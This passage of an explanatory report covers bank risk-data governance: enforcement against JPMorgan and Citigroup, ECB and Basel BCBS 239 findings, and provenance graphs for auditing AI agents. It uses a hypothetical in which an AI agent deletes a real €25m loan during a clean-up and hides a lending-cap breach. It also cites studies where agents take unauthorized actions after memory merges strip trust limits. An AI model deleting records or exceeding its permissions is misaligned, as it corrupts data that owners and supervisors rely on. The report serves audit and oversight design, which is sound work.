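The gap was also hard to see from the firm's description of its coverage. In September 2020, while settling earlier CFTC charges of market manipulation, JPMorgan said its systems monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. At that time, the systems were missing nearly all the order messages on one market. The firm says it learned of the gaps only in June 2021, while connecting a new exchange.

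A bank spokesperson said in March 2024 that the bank had identified the problem itself and that its review of the missed data had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients or the market, Banking Dive reported. The bank could do this review only because records of the orders still existed outside the surveillance systems.

The OCC's *Consent Order* on remedies, issued the same day as the fine, required the bank to automatically reconcile order and trade data from trading venues, and to use other controls where automation was not available. The OCC ended that order on 30 March 2026. PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade* quotes the agency as saying only that the bank's safety, soundness and legal compliance did not require the order to continue.

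The OCC had also required JPMorgan to keep an accurate and complete inventory of the venues where it trades. Without one, the bank could reconcile every feed it knew about and still miss a venue that had never been connected.

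## Accountability: who answers for data in a bank

Reconciliation can show that €25m is missing from system A, but somebody then has to find out why, restore the loan and correct every report that used the wrong figure. If nobody has that job, the discrepancy may remain unresolved for months while each department waits for another to act. Accountability for data means a particular person or unit has to explain the data, keep them good enough for their purpose and get errors fixed.

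Accountability differs from access, authorship and technical custody, although one person may have several of these. Access is the ability to read or change data, which the agent had when it deleted the loan. Authorship belongs to whoever made an entry or change, so a loan officer was the author of the original record and the agent of its deletion. Technical custody means running and protecting the system, which is the IT department's job.

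Even if another unit answers for the agent's conduct, the bank still needs someone to answer for the €775m figure, whichever person or program changed it. The loan officer entered the loan correctly, and the IT department can show that system A received a valid delete command and carried it out. The agent can't take on the duty, because its run is over and the bank can't hold it to a repair deadline.

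### Roles in the ECB guide

The ECB's 2024 guide makes data owners responsible for key risk indicators and critical data elements along the whole path from capture to report. They help define quality controls with the people who use the data, and make sure that the data are accurate, complete and on time and that someone repairs any faults. If responsibility instead changed hands at the edge of each system, the reporting team could show that its inputs matched system A and that its sum was right, but it would have no duty to look for a missing loan.

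Other parts of the bank set rules for the data owners or check their work. A central data governance function writes the policies, oversees how departments apply them and monitors data quality. An independent validation function tests whether the bank's processes for gathering and reporting risk data work as intended, in every material subsidiary and for every type of risk. Internal audit periodically reviews all of this work, including the validation. The board approves the framework, provides the money and staff, and accepts responsibility for the quality of risk data.

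| Role | What it would do about the deleted loan |
|---|---|
| Data owner | Confirm that the loan exists, have it restored in system A and get every affected report corrected |
| Central data governance function | Find out whether agents or staff can delete loans the same way elsewhere, and tighten the policy on deletions |
| Independent validation | Remove a test loan from a copy of system A and see whether the bank's controls notice |
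| Internal audit | Check some months later that the repair has lasted and that the validators' test was sound |
| Named board member | Secure the resources for the repair and inform the other directors |

Some of this work should happen before any error occurs. The central function's role in system changes also covers new tools, so it should have had a say before the agents were allowed to delete loans. The validators should have asked whether the ledger was independent of system A. They are better placed to ask than the data owner, who helped design the controls and may be slow to see gaps in them.

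The ECB wants the board to choose one or two of its executive members to put the data framework into practice. It regards the chief risk officer, alone or with the chief financial officer, as a pragmatic choice. The other directors still remain accountable for the whole framework. The ECB also expects directors to understand data management and IT well enough to judge how these affect the bank, and to receive regular training.

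If a bank makes the chief risk officer responsible for the data framework, that executive could also be responsible for the people who test it, because validation is often part of the risk department. Where one department does both jobs, the ECB asks the bank to separate the duties and limit conflicts of interest.

A board would not normally hear about a single €25m loan, but it might well hear about this one because the error hid a breach of the bank's lending cap. The ECB expects boards to set data quality indicators, monitor them regularly and follow up on serious deviations.

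### The ECB's signed Management Report

Since 2023 the ECB has asked the boards of the large banks it supervises to sign a statement about their data. The ECB's *Sound risk data reporting* (2025) describes this annual exercise, called the Management Report on data governance and data quality. The board gives a formal signature in response to a list of data quality measures with the values already filled in, and the bank answers a questionnaire about how it governs its data. The ECB uses the exercise to tell boards what it expects, hold them accountable for the data they submit to supervisors, and find weaknesses in how banks aggregate data.

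The 2024 exercise covered 105 banks. Board members knew more about data governance and data quality than in the previous year's pilot, but critical deficiencies remained. Banks reported that they did not yet fully meet the ECB's expectations. These reports are somewhat credible because the results affect the scores the ECB gives each bank in its annual review, so a bank has little reason to exaggerate its faults. The actual situation could be worse, as it was in 2009, when supervisors found banks' self-assessments too positive.

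The ECB compares the answers with two numerical scores. One rates the data that banks send to supervisors for accuracy, completeness and punctuality. The other estimates reliability from the revisions banks make to figures they have already submitted. Revisions are an imperfect guide, because a bank that found the missing €25m and corrected its figures would have more revisions than a bank that never noticed the error.

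The signature also covers only the risk data that banks submit to supervisors, so it may not cover an internal report, even one that executives use to decide on a loan.

### Citigroup's orders and penalties

In the summer of 2020 Citibank, Citigroup's main bank, mistakenly paid about $900m to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Banking Dive reported that Citibank made the payment manually and blamed human error. On 7 October 2020 the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered Citibank and Citigroup to improve their risk management, data governance and internal controls. The OCC also imposed a $400m penalty.

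Banking Dive attributes the OCC's order partly to the Revlon payment, and quotes the order's demand that the bank redesign its systems to "minimize manual inputting and adjustments", which may refer to the mistake. The agencies gave older and broader reasons. The OCC (2020) cited a long-standing failure to establish effective risk management, data governance and internal controls, and tied the $400m penalty to all of these together. The Federal Reserve's order, which the group attached to Citigroup's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2020), does not mention Revlon. It lists weaknesses in data quality management and regulatory reporting, as well as in compliance, capital planning and liquidity. It also refers to faults covered by orders from 2013 and 2015 that the group had not adequately fixed.

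These reasons do not show that poor data governance caused the Revlon payment, since a bank could have an owner for every data item and still send money by mistake. The orders are better evidence of how hard it is to repair a large bank's data after supervisors demand it.

The Federal Reserve's order gave Citigroup's board 120 days to explain how it would hold senior managers to the repair deadlines and align their pay with the group's risk management aims. The group also had to describe what its completed data quality program would look like and how it would show that the program was "producing timely and accurate data". Until then, it had to keep temporary controls in place to limit the harm from poor data.

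Almost four years later, both agencies found the repair too slow.

| Date | Agency | Penalty | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | OCC | $400m | Long-standing failures in risk management, data governance and internal controls |
| July 2024 | OCC | $75m | Too little progress under the 2020 order, and no process to monitor how data problems affected regulatory reports |
| July 2024 | Federal Reserve | $60.6m | Missed milestones in the data quality plan, and inadequate temporary controls |

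The 2024 penalties concern data much more directly than the first one did. The Federal Reserve's *Order of Assessment of a Civil Money Penalty Issued Upon Consent* relies on 2023 examinations that found continuing deficiencies in data quality management and ineffective temporary controls. The OCC found that Citibank lacked processes to monitor how data quality problems affected its regulatory reports. Such monitoring depends on forward tracing.

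The OCC also amended its 2020 order. According to the OCC (2024), Citibank had made meaningful progress overall, but weaknesses persisted, particularly in data, and the amendment was meant to make the bank prioritize the repair and give it enough resources. Citigroup's *Citi Statement on OCC Removal of Amendment to Consent Order* (2025) explains that the amendment required Citibank to submit a process for reviewing those resources. The OCC removed the amendment on 18 December 2025, but its 2020 order and the Federal Reserve's order remained in place.

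In American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action*, the bank's chief financial officer, Mark Mason, named data for regulatory reporting as the area that most needed further progress. The bank had spent just under $3.5bn on risk management improvements in 2025. A month later, in Citigroup's *Citi Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), the group reported that more than 80% of its improvement programs were at or nearly at their target state. This figure is the group's own and counts finished or nearly finished programs, not errors removed from the data.

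Citigroup now hopes to end the 2020 orders. PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Citigroup aims to give regulators an internal audit of its work by the first quarter of 2027.

A new error came to light in November 2026, when Citigroup's UK securities unit was reported to have understated its risk-weighted assets by about $35bn (The Business Times, *Citi incorrectly booked trades, underestimated risky assets by US$35 billion, sources say*, 2026). Risk-weighted assets count riskier assets more heavily and determine how much capital a bank needs. Unnamed sources said the unit had recorded trades using an internal model that regulators had not approved for those trades. Citigroup described the problem as an "internal capital modelling issue" that it had found and resolved that summer, and said the unit had met the regulatory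 minimum throughout.

The understatement reportedly equalled 23% of the unit's risk-weighted assets at the end of 2025 (Butcher, *The apparent departure of Citi's UK chief risk officer*). An employee noticed it, and Citigroup put about $3bn of capital into the unit, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*花旗发生350亿美元记账失误*, 2026). The error may have had more to do with permission to use a model than with data quality, so it is weak evidence about the data program.

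### Whether named owners improve data

Critics can object that naming owners produces signatures rather than better data, and Citigroup's history partly supports them. The Federal Reserve told the board to hold managers accountable, the chief operating officer has led the repair since March 2023, and all nine of Citibank's directors signed the OCC's 2024 penalty order. Responsibility at the top was clear, but data remained the hardest part to finish.

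In the exposure example, the owner of the figure could have approved €775m in good faith, because the total matched the current data in all three systems. An owner may also lack the power to fix a fault. If only the IT department can change system A and another executive controls its budget, the owner can report the fault every month without getting it repaired. The ECB's inspectors found that some banks had assigned data ownership badly, so the named owner may also be the wrong person.

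Personal liability might make people more careful about what they sign. As Butcher points out, people in designated senior management roles at UK banks can face significant individual fines if their bank breaks the rules. That gives them a reason to ask harder questions, but also to collect paperwork that would protect them later. Liability did not prevent the $35bn understatement in the UK, though one error isn't enough to judge how many others liability has prevented.

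The evidence in favour of named ownership is also limited. The ECB has observed that choosing one or two responsible board members makes the framework easier to implement and keeps the board's attention on data, but its guide gives no figures. The Management Report found greater awareness among directors, but this does not necessarily mean fewer errors. The Citigroup case is also inconclusive, because supervisors acted against the bank because its controls were already weak, and nobody can observe how its data would have fared without the pressure on its board.

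Ownership does not detect errors, as the objection says. No signature would have revealed the €25m gap without a second record to compare. But once a comparison has revealed a gap, ownership determines whether anybody has to act, and a break that nobody owns can stay open through many reporting dates. A bank can test whether its owners act on breaks by checking how long breaks stay open, how often the same fault returns and whether an owner has ever held back a report.

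The bank could also require an owner who signs off an exposure figure to attach the latest comparison with the ledger, a list of open breaks and confirmation that the ledger does not draw its balances from the lending systems. The owner of the €775m figure would then have had to disclose the €25m break or admit that nobody had made an independent comparison.

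## What supervisors found when they assessed banks

Lineage, reconciliation and a named owner could each have helped with the €25m loan, if the bank had them. Supervisors have been checking since 2013 whether large banks have them. Most of the public evidence comes from the Basel Committee's ratings of the world's largest banks and from the ECB's reviews and inspections.

### The Basel ratings of 2017, 2019 and 2022

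In each round, national supervisors filled in a common template about the global systemically important banks in their countries. They scored every bank on each of the eleven principles addressed to banks, using a scale from 1 to 4:

- 4: the bank fully complies
- 3: the bank largely complies and needs only minor actions
- 2: the bank is materially non-compliant and needs significant actions
- 1: the bank has not adopted the principle

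| | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks rated | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Banks with a 4 on every principle | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Average ratings | Starting point | Higher on every principle | Higher than in 2017 overall, mixed since 2019 |

The numbers of banks rated come from the Basel Committee's 2023 report. Its 2020 report gave the 2019 sample as 34 banks. The 2022 list includes no Chinese banks, which may explain the difference.

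Between 2017 and 2019 the number of fully compliant banks fell from three to none, while the average rating rose on every principle. This can happen because a single 3 among eleven ratings is enough to cost a bank its full compliance. Suppose each bank had an 80% chance of a 4 on each principle, and the principles were independent of one another. The share of banks with eleven 4s would be:

0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.086, or about 9%

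That is fewer than three banks out of 31. The calculation is only an illustration, because the real principles depend on each other, but it shows how a group with mostly good ratings can include very few fully compliant banks. In 2022, most banks did have ratings of 3 and 4.

In the 2019 round, the Basel Committee reported that nine banks were materially non-compliant with Principle 2, on data architecture and IT. By 2022, ratings for Principle 1, governance, were more spread out. More banks had the top rating of 4 than in 2019, but more also had a 2 and one had dropped to a 1, so the average fell slightly. Averages also fell for timeliness and for the accuracy of reports, and they hardly changed for completeness, adaptability and clarity. There was no principle on which every bank had a 4.

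Banks' forecasts were far too optimistic. In the 2019 round, 23 banks expected to comply fully or largely by the end of 2020, and 11 gave a later date. In June 2022, only two complied fully.

### ECB reviews and inspections

The ECB's 2018 review relied mostly on documents. Supervisory teams applied the same checks to 25 banks, using each bank's description of its systems, its assessment of its own progress and its plans for closing the gaps. The review also included two practical tests, the lineage exercise and a fire drill. None of the banks had fully implemented BCBS 239, and the weaknesses came mainly from unclear responsibility for data quality.

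The review also found that in a few cases banks needed around 60 days to produce reports on credit risk or on the effect of interest rates on their loans and deposits, and around 30 days even under stress. According to the ECB's 2024 guide, monthly risk reports in many cases took 40 or more working days. At that speed, the example bank's credit officer would receive the report on end-of-March exposures in late May, after the April figures were due.

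The guide also mentions large-scale miscalculations of key risk ratios and limits, which it attributes to reconciliation errors, extensive manual adjustments, inconsistent or incomplete data and weak controls. This finding is especially relevant because it concerns figures that were actually wrong, while most of the others concern processes that could produce wrong figures. The guide does not give the number of banks that made such errors or the size of the errors.

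In 2019 the ECB wrote to all the banks it supervises directly and urged them to make substantial improvements. Progress remained insufficient, and in 2022 the ECB began a three-year campaign of on-site inspections, which covered around a third of these banks and followed the same procedure at each. The ECB's summary of the first inspections describes boards that paid too little attention, data frameworks that left out material risks, and old systems too inflexible for a crisis. Banks also kept correcting the same errors by hand because they had not repaired the data at source. The example bank would be doing the same if its staff added €25m to the report every month and never restored the loan in system A.

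The ECB followed up in 2024 with targeted reviews of a representative sample of banks. All of them had a data governance framework, but many of the frameworks did not cover the whole path of the data from capture to final report. Some excluded subsidiaries that met the bank's own criteria for inclusion. Many banks had not compared their practices with BCBS 239 recently or regularly, and banks repeatedly failed to give a credible date for finishing the work.

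Inspectors can look at systems and question staff, so their findings deserve more weight than those from a review of documents. If the ECB had sent inspectors mainly to banks it was already worried about, the results would make the whole sector look worse than it was. The 2024 reviews reduce this concern because they found significant gaps in a representative sample.

### What a fire drill tests

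In a fire drill, a supervisor asks a bank for particular figures at short notice, as if a crisis had begun. Suppose the example bank's policy requires it to be able to total its exposure to any borrower within a day. A reviewer can read the policy and confirm that the board approved it and that someone is responsible for it. But a supervisor would have to request an actual total by the next evening to discover that one subsidiary identifies the borrower by a different number, or that the only person who understands the spreadsheet is away.

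For its 2018 review, the ECB asked banks for selected liquidity data, which show whether a bank has enough cash and easily sold assets to meet its payments. Some banks could not supply group-wide figures in the short time allowed, and some subsidiaries missed the deadline. Some banks also could not show that they could aggregate data more often under stress, because they had no procedure for this.

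The ECB had each bank's internal audit department or validation unit check the quality of the submitted figures. Without such a check, a drill tests only how fast a bank can report, and the example bank could pass by reporting €775m within an hour.

A drill is also short, and a bank may get through it by assigning extra staff. The pandemic tested banks for much longer. According to the Basel Committee, some banks struggled when supervisors asked for detailed information more often, and resorted to manual work that they might not be able to sustain in a long crisis. Only some countries' supervisors used fire drills at the time of the 2022 round, and the Committee recommended that supervisors use them more.

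### Banks' ratings of themselves

Banks tended to rate their own compliance higher than their supervisors did. The Basel Committee describes some banks that had considered themselves fully compliant for several rounds while they still had serious bank-wide data problems and repair programmes that would take years. It does not say how many banks this applied to or how much the ratings differed.

Differences in scope could explain the gap without any dishonesty by the banks. Most of these banks thought BCBS 239 covered less than the data problems they were trying to fix, and banks are primarily responsible for defining the scope of their own compliance. A bank could apply the principles to ten important reports, bring all ten up to standard and call itself compliant, even if its managers relied on fifty others that nobody had checked. A supervisor who expected all sixty to meet the standard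 would give the same bank a lower rating.

The form of the question may also affect how banks answer. In the ECB's 2024 Management Report exercise, which asked detailed questions and required the board's signature, banks did acknowledge that they fell short.

### Falling scores and closer scrutiny

A bank's rating can fall because the bank got worse or because its supervisor examined it more closely. Suppose a supervisor read a bank's policies in 2019 and gave it a 3 for timeliness. In 2022 the supervisor sent inspectors, who found that the main risk report had always been late. The supervisor then lowered the rating to 2, even though nothing at the bank had changed.

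The Basel Committee says that two developments might explain part of the change after 2019. Supervisors in certain countries had adopted more intrusive methods, and the pandemic had exposed previously unnoticed weaknesses. The Committee had given a related explanation for the downgrades in the 2019 round, saying that banks had analysed their data in more depth and widened the scope of their projects, and that some supervisors had refined their expectations.

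Neither report estimates the size of the effect. One way to estimate it would be to compare countries where supervisors changed their methods with countries where they did not, but outsiders can't do this because the Committee publishes its results without naming banks or countries.

The ratings are good evidence that few large banks met every principle in 2022. If supervisors had looked less closely before, the earlier ratings were probably too generous. That makes the low 2022 count more believable, but it also makes the ratings weak evidence that banks' data got worse after 2019.

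### Explanations for the slow progress

Supervisors most often blame old and fragmented systems. The Basel Committee found that banks expecting to comply only after 2020 struggled mainly with data architecture and IT. Repair projects depended on one another, so a delay in one held up the rest, and mergers kept adding systems to connect.

Old systems make the work hard, but they only partly explain why it has taken so long. In 2018 the ECB cited an estimate that the largest banks generally need five or six years to comply fully. The 2022 round came more than nine years after the Basel Committee published the principles. A bank's board could have decided in that time to replace or connect its systems, so the remaining delay is partly due to money and priorities.

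One possible explanation is that boards paid too little attention. The Basel Committee judged that banks' programmes were often underfunded and too limited in scope. Its case studies include banks where the chief executive chaired the committee that monitored the work, which supervisors considered important to the banks' success. But the Committee selected these cases to illustrate good practice, and it does not report how many struggling banks had the same arrangement. It also warns that strong governance alone cannot overcome old systems and manual processes, and Citigroup's slow repair fits that warning.

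The ECB suspects that banks concentrate on the cost and difficulty of repairs and give less thought to the benefits. This may be reasonable given what they can see, because a budget shows the cost of a new system but not the errors it would prevent.

Many of the failures were too clear to be explained by the generality of the principles. BCBS 239 asks for timely data but sets no general deadline, and supervisors' expectations vary with a bank's size and business, which could explain disagreements over borderline cases. But a subsidiary that misses a stated deadline has failed under any interpretation, and so has a monthly report that takes two months to produce.

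According to the ECB's 2024 guide, a bank can usually spend at most 20 working days on a monthly or quarterly risk report and still react in time. This figure makes it easier to test whether vague wording was a large part of the problem. If it was, production times in the euro area should fall noticeably now that banks have a number to aim for.

Supervisors may have been too lenient. In the 2022 round, the Basel Committee found that they mostly sent follow-up letters or required banks to arrange independent reviews. They very rarely restricted dividends or business activities, or made banks hold extra capital, even though several banks had made little progress. This finding is fairly credible because it came from the supervisors themselves, even though it reflects badly on them.

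It is harder to know whether tougher measures would have worked. Citigroup missed milestones in its repair plan even after its 2020 penalty. A fair test would compare banks that supervisors penalised with similar banks that received only letters. But supervisors probably save penalties for the worst cases, so the penalised banks could look slower to fix their problems even if the penalties had helped.

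All these causes are supervisors' judgements about why banks fell short. The reports do not measure how much each one contributed, and they could all be true. Old systems make repairs expensive, and a board has little reason to pay for those repairs if it can't see what bad data costs the bank and expects only a letter if it misses the deadline.

### Whether compliance improved decisions or reduced losses

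The case for BCBS 239 depends on better data leading to better decisions, but there is little evidence that it does. The ECB notes that banks rarely keep systematic records of losses caused by poor data, so the harm often goes unmeasured or is underestimated.

The exposure example shows why. The wrong report gave the bank €15m of room under its €790m cap. Suppose the bank used that room and lent the borrower another €15m. Its true exposure would then be €815m, or €25m over the cap. If the borrower later failed and the bank recovered 40% of what it was owed, the loss on the extra loan would be:

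€15m × 0.60 = €9m

The bank's accounts would record €9m as an ordinary credit loss. To classify it as a data loss, somebody would have to find the deleted loan and show that the bank would not have lent the money if it had known the correct total.

The ECB's guide cites industry studies on the economic benefits of accurate data, such as two from 2017 by McKinsey and Deloitte. Both firms advise banks on this kind of work, so they have a commercial interest in finding such benefits.

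The ECB reports that during the pandemic, banks with strong risk data could adjust their limits for the industries that suffered most. It also describes a bank that closed a portfolio in a market crisis without substantial losses, but it credits that result to early stress tests and to cautious margin requirements, which made clients put up more collateral. Good data may well have helped with both, but a bank with average data and the same caution might have done as well.

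The ECB also cites the Swiss supervisor's report on the 2023 banking turmoil, which suggests that weak data aggregation often leaves managers without timely and accurate information at crucial moments. Credit Suisse, which collapsed in March 2023, was one of the 31 banks in the 2022 round. The Basel Committee does not publish results for individual banks, so Credit Suisse's ratings cannot be used as a small test of whether poor scores predict trouble.

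None of this evidence compares losses at banks that complied with losses at similar banks that did not. Compliance plausibly helps, because a bank that cannot total its exposures in time has to make decisions without that total. The size of the benefit is unknown, and so is whether it exceeds the cost. Banks could begin to find out by estimating the financial effect of each error in their registers of data quality issues, including the effect of any lending or trading decision that relied on the wrong figure.

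### Sanctions and priorities up to late 2026

The Basel Committee's newsletter of January 2026 describes many of the same difficulties as its earlier reports. Some banks still struggle to produce accurate and complete reports on request, particularly in a crisis. Resistance to change, fragmented responsibilities and too little attention from senior managers still slow the work at some banks. The Committee suggests that banks practise producing unplanned reports in calm periods. The newsletter draws on discussions with supervisors and the industry and contains no ratings, so it can't show whether more than two banks now comply fully.

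The ECB has prepared stronger measures. In its 2024 guide, it warned that banks that miss their deadlines could face sanctions or higher capital requirements, and that it could remove board members in severe cases. In February 2025, it said it could also impose periodic penalty payments, which add up for as long as a bank fails to comply.

After its 2025 review of banks, the ECB reported that it had used legally binding measures against severe weaknesses found in inspections and was ready to use enforcement measures where old deficiencies persisted. These statements cover weaknesses of all kinds, so they show a tougher approach in general, but not that any bank has paid a penalty over its risk data.

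Risk data have also remained prominent in the ECB's plans. In its priorities for 2025–27, the ECB singled them out as an area where banks needed to fix known faults promptly. For 2026–28, according to a summary by the law firm A&L Goodbody, it planned further reviews and inspections of banks that needed closer assessment or already had severe findings. The ECB (2026) said its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29*, published on 19 November 2026, would focus on banks' financial and operational resilience.

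Citigroup's US penalties in 2020 and 2024 totalled $535.6m, though not all of that was for poor data. Since December 2025, the OCC has lifted some of its demands on Citibank and JPMorgan. Both banks had spent years fixing problems, so these decisions alone don't show that US supervisors have lowered their standards for banks' data.

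## Provenance graphs for agent work

Supervisors found that many banks had trouble tracing data through programs that run in much the same way every month. Tracing data through AI agents is harder because they choose their steps as they run, so nobody can map those steps in advance. A bank has to record each step as it happens and link it to its input and output data. These records form a provenance graph, a set of items joined by labelled links that people can follow in either direction.

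### The W3C PROV model

A widely adopted model for such graphs comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three core types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a loan record or a report.
- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities, as a calculation does.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

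An agent in this sense can be a person, an organisation or running software. In the exposure example, the bank, the head of its lending unit and the AI agent that deleted the loan would all be agents.

Named relations connect these types. W3C put the names in the past tense because they describe what happened.

| Relation | Meaning | Exposure example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | The calculation used the exchange rate |
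| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced a new entity | The €775m report wasGeneratedBy the calculation |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The report wasAttributedTo the AI agent that wrote it |
| wasInformedBy | One activity used something that another generated | The calculation wasInformedBy the clean-up |
| wasInvalidatedBy | An activity destroyed or ended an entity | The €25m loan record wasInvalidatedBy the delete call |

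The "fixed aspects" in the definition of an entity matter for data that change. W3C suggests treating a car driven from Boston to Cambridge as two entities, "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge". Likewise, system A before the deletion and system A after it should be separate entities.

### How PROV-AGENT records model and tool calls

PROV has no specific types for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. Most of the team works at Oak Ridge and Argonne, two US national laboratories that are starting to use AI agents in scientific computing. Some software for building agents already logs prompts and responses, but usually separately from the records of the surrounding work, so a scientist might find both the model's response and the experiment's results but be unable to connect them.

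In PROV-AGENT, prompts and responses are entities, while model calls and tool executions are activities. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generates a response. A wasAttributedTo relation links the response to the AI agent. If a tool's work depended on a model's response, a wasInformedBy relation links the tool execution to the model call. The same graph includes ordinary programs and their data, so a user can trace a result back through both agent and program steps.

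The team built the capture software on Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. A programmer adds a one-line marker above a tool's code, and Flowcept saves the inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. A wrapper around the model passes on each prompt and saves it with the response and the model's name and settings. A central service combines the records in one database. If a programmer forgets the marker or calls the model without the wrapper, that step could be missing from the graph. The first version of the software also stores only an AI agent's name and identifier, so an auditor would have to find out elsewhere which version of the agent had run.

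Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on metal 3D printing. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a physics model predicts how different printer settings would affect the next layers, and another program scores the predictions. An AI agent then uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose a setting. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision could affect the rest of a print with thousands of layers.

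The demonstration consists of five example queries. They trace a decision back to its first input, show the options and reasoning for one layer, retrieve the prompt behind a surprising decision, follow a decision's effects to the last layer, and locate the origin and spread of wrong data. The queries ran on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished.

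The results show that the graph can hold the links these queries need. Souza and colleagues did not measure how much the capture slowed the work, how many events it missed, or whether people found the causes of errors more often with the graph. Also, somebody can only run the query about a surprising decision after noticing the surprise, and nobody had noticed it with the €775m report.

### The €775m report as a graph

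Suppose the bank had recorded its agents' work this way. The graph would contain these steps:

1. A read call used system A as it stood before the clean-up (€420m) and generated a list of twelve loans.
2. A model call used a prompt with the clean-up instruction and the list. It generated a response that requested the deletion of one loan.
3. The delete call wasInformedBy that model call. It used system A before the clean-up and generated system A after the clean-up (€395m). The €25m loan record wasInvalidatedBy the delete call.
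4. The calculation used system A after the clean-up, systems B and C, and the exchange rate. It generated the €775m report.
5. Two later activities used the €775m report. One generated the bank's monthly report on lending limits and the other its quarterly risk report to the board.

The credit officer might first ask which inputs preceded the deletion. The graph leads back from the delete call to the model call, its prompt, the list of twelve loans and system A as it was before the clean-up. The officer could read the instruction and see the two loans that looked alike.

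The officer might also ask which later reports used the figure. The graph leads forward from the €775m report to the limits report, which wrongly showed €15m of room, and to the board report. If an analyst had typed the figure into an email, the graph would not include the email.

Both answers depend on recording the two versions of system A as separate items. If the graph had only one item called "system A", it would show that the delete call and the calculation had both used it, but not that the calculation had used what the deletion left behind. The bank would not need to copy the whole system each time, because a version number and a record of each change would be enough to distinguish the versions.

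### What a model's answer depends on

Not all the inputs that preceded the deletion caused it. W3C illustrates a similar distinction with a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. PROV has a separate relation for derivation, wasDerivedFrom, but W3C lets others decide when it applies.

That decision is difficult with language models, because a model processes everything in its context, meaning everything it reads before it responds. Suppose the clean-up agent's context held the bank's rules on duplicates, the twelve loans, and a colleague's email complaining that system A was full of duplicates. Any of these might have influenced the deletion.

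The bank could record the whole context as the source of the response. This would be accurate as a record of use, but it would overstate dependence. The problem grows with the length of the run. If each step adds one item to the context and nothing leaves it, step 1 has one source, step 2 has two, and so on. A run of 1,000 steps would have:

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 links

Tracing the last step back would return every item in the run, which is hardly more useful than the log itself.

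The bank could instead record only the sources that the agent cites. The agent might cite the two similar loans and leave out the email, even if the email had made it more likely to see duplicates. A citation is also part of the agent's own account of its work and shares the weaknesses of such accounts.

Database provenance avoids this choice because the query is known and each operation has a rule for combining its sources. A model's arithmetic is also fixed, and anyone with the model could in principle list every multiplication. But nearly all of the context enters into that arithmetic, so the list would again link the response to nearly all of it. There is no readable rule for how the email and the loans combined to produce a deletion.

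What remains is to ask how the outcome would have changed without a given input. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define causal contribution in this way. Their definition concerns parties, such as the developer of a tool, but the same idea works for an input:

contribution of the email = P(deletion with the email) − P(deletion without it)

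Suppose the bank repeated the clean-up 100 times with the email and 100 times without it, and the agent deleted the loan in 60 of the runs with the email and 10 of the runs without it. The email's estimated contribution to the deletion would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Hu and colleagues call their measure a "theoretical anchor" because nobody observes it directly; the real run happened only once, with the email in the context.

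Removing one input at a time can also give the wrong answer. If two colleagues had sent similar emails, removing either one might change nothing, so neither would appear to matter even if the pair had caused the deletion. How-provenance handles this case for database queries because it records the alternative ways to reach a result. With a model, the bank would have to test combinations of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million possible combinations.

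Hu and colleagues also trained monitors to predict from the early part of a run whether an AI agent would fail. The monitors did clearly better than random guessing on four sets of test tasks, which the team presents as evidence that a causal signal can be estimated during a run. But a monitor can predict failure from a symptom. One of the warning signs in the study was an explicit error message, which might result from the real mistake without causing the failure.

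A more modest approach is to record "used" for everything in the context, and "wasDerivedFrom" only where there is separate evidence, noting what that evidence is. If the loan number in the delete call appears in only one row of the list, the number almost certainly came from that row. This doesn't explain why the agent chose that loan, so the graph should leave the reason for that choice unspecified.

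Banks can also reduce the problem by limiting what a model reads. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes systems that keep a tool's output in a variable, so the model can pass the data on without seeing it. Content the model never receives can't influence it directly. Similarly, if an agent uses a database query to add up the loans, ordinary database provenance applies to the sum. Neither method would have helped much with the clean-up, because the agent had to read the loans to compare them.

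### Summaries, memory and delegation

The graph described so far covers only text that stays in the context unchanged. During a long run, the harness may replace older text with a summary, save notes for later runs, or pass part of the job to another AI agent. Shah and Kathrotia argue that the harness should write a record at each of these points, because ordinary logs of prompts and tool calls don't show what was lost or changed.

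| Change | What the harness should record | What this could reveal in the exposure example |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing older context | Instructions and identifiers that the summary kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full text | The summary dropped a rule against deleting loans without checking their contracts |
| Saving a note to memory | The note's source, how far to trust it, who wrote it and any check of its content | "System A contains duplicates" came from one colleague's email |
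| Merging notes | The original notes, their authority, and any that newer notes replaced | The merged note presented the colleague's complaint as an established fact |
| Delegating to another agent | The task, data and permissions passed on, and the result returned | The reporting agent received a "clean" list that did not mention the deletion |

These losses seem common. Shah and Kathrotia cite one set of tests in which summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. In another, merging notes removed limits on how far to trust a source in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. This led to unauthorized actions, but storing a label for the source's authority with each note prevented them.

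However, labels raise the dependence problem again. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one doubtful web page marks the whole summary as doubtful, but a higher level would give the page's content more trust than it warrants. The harness could summarize trusted and untrusted text separately, or track the source of each claim. It could also replace old tool results with placeholders and fetch the originals when the agent needs them.

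A complete copy of the prompt may not include everything that influenced the model. The server running the model may store a processed form of earlier text to avoid reprocessing it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers abandoned part of a run but did not clear this stored state. The stored state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt. A harness that undoes a step should therefore record whether the server's stored state was also reset.

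### Log size and delay

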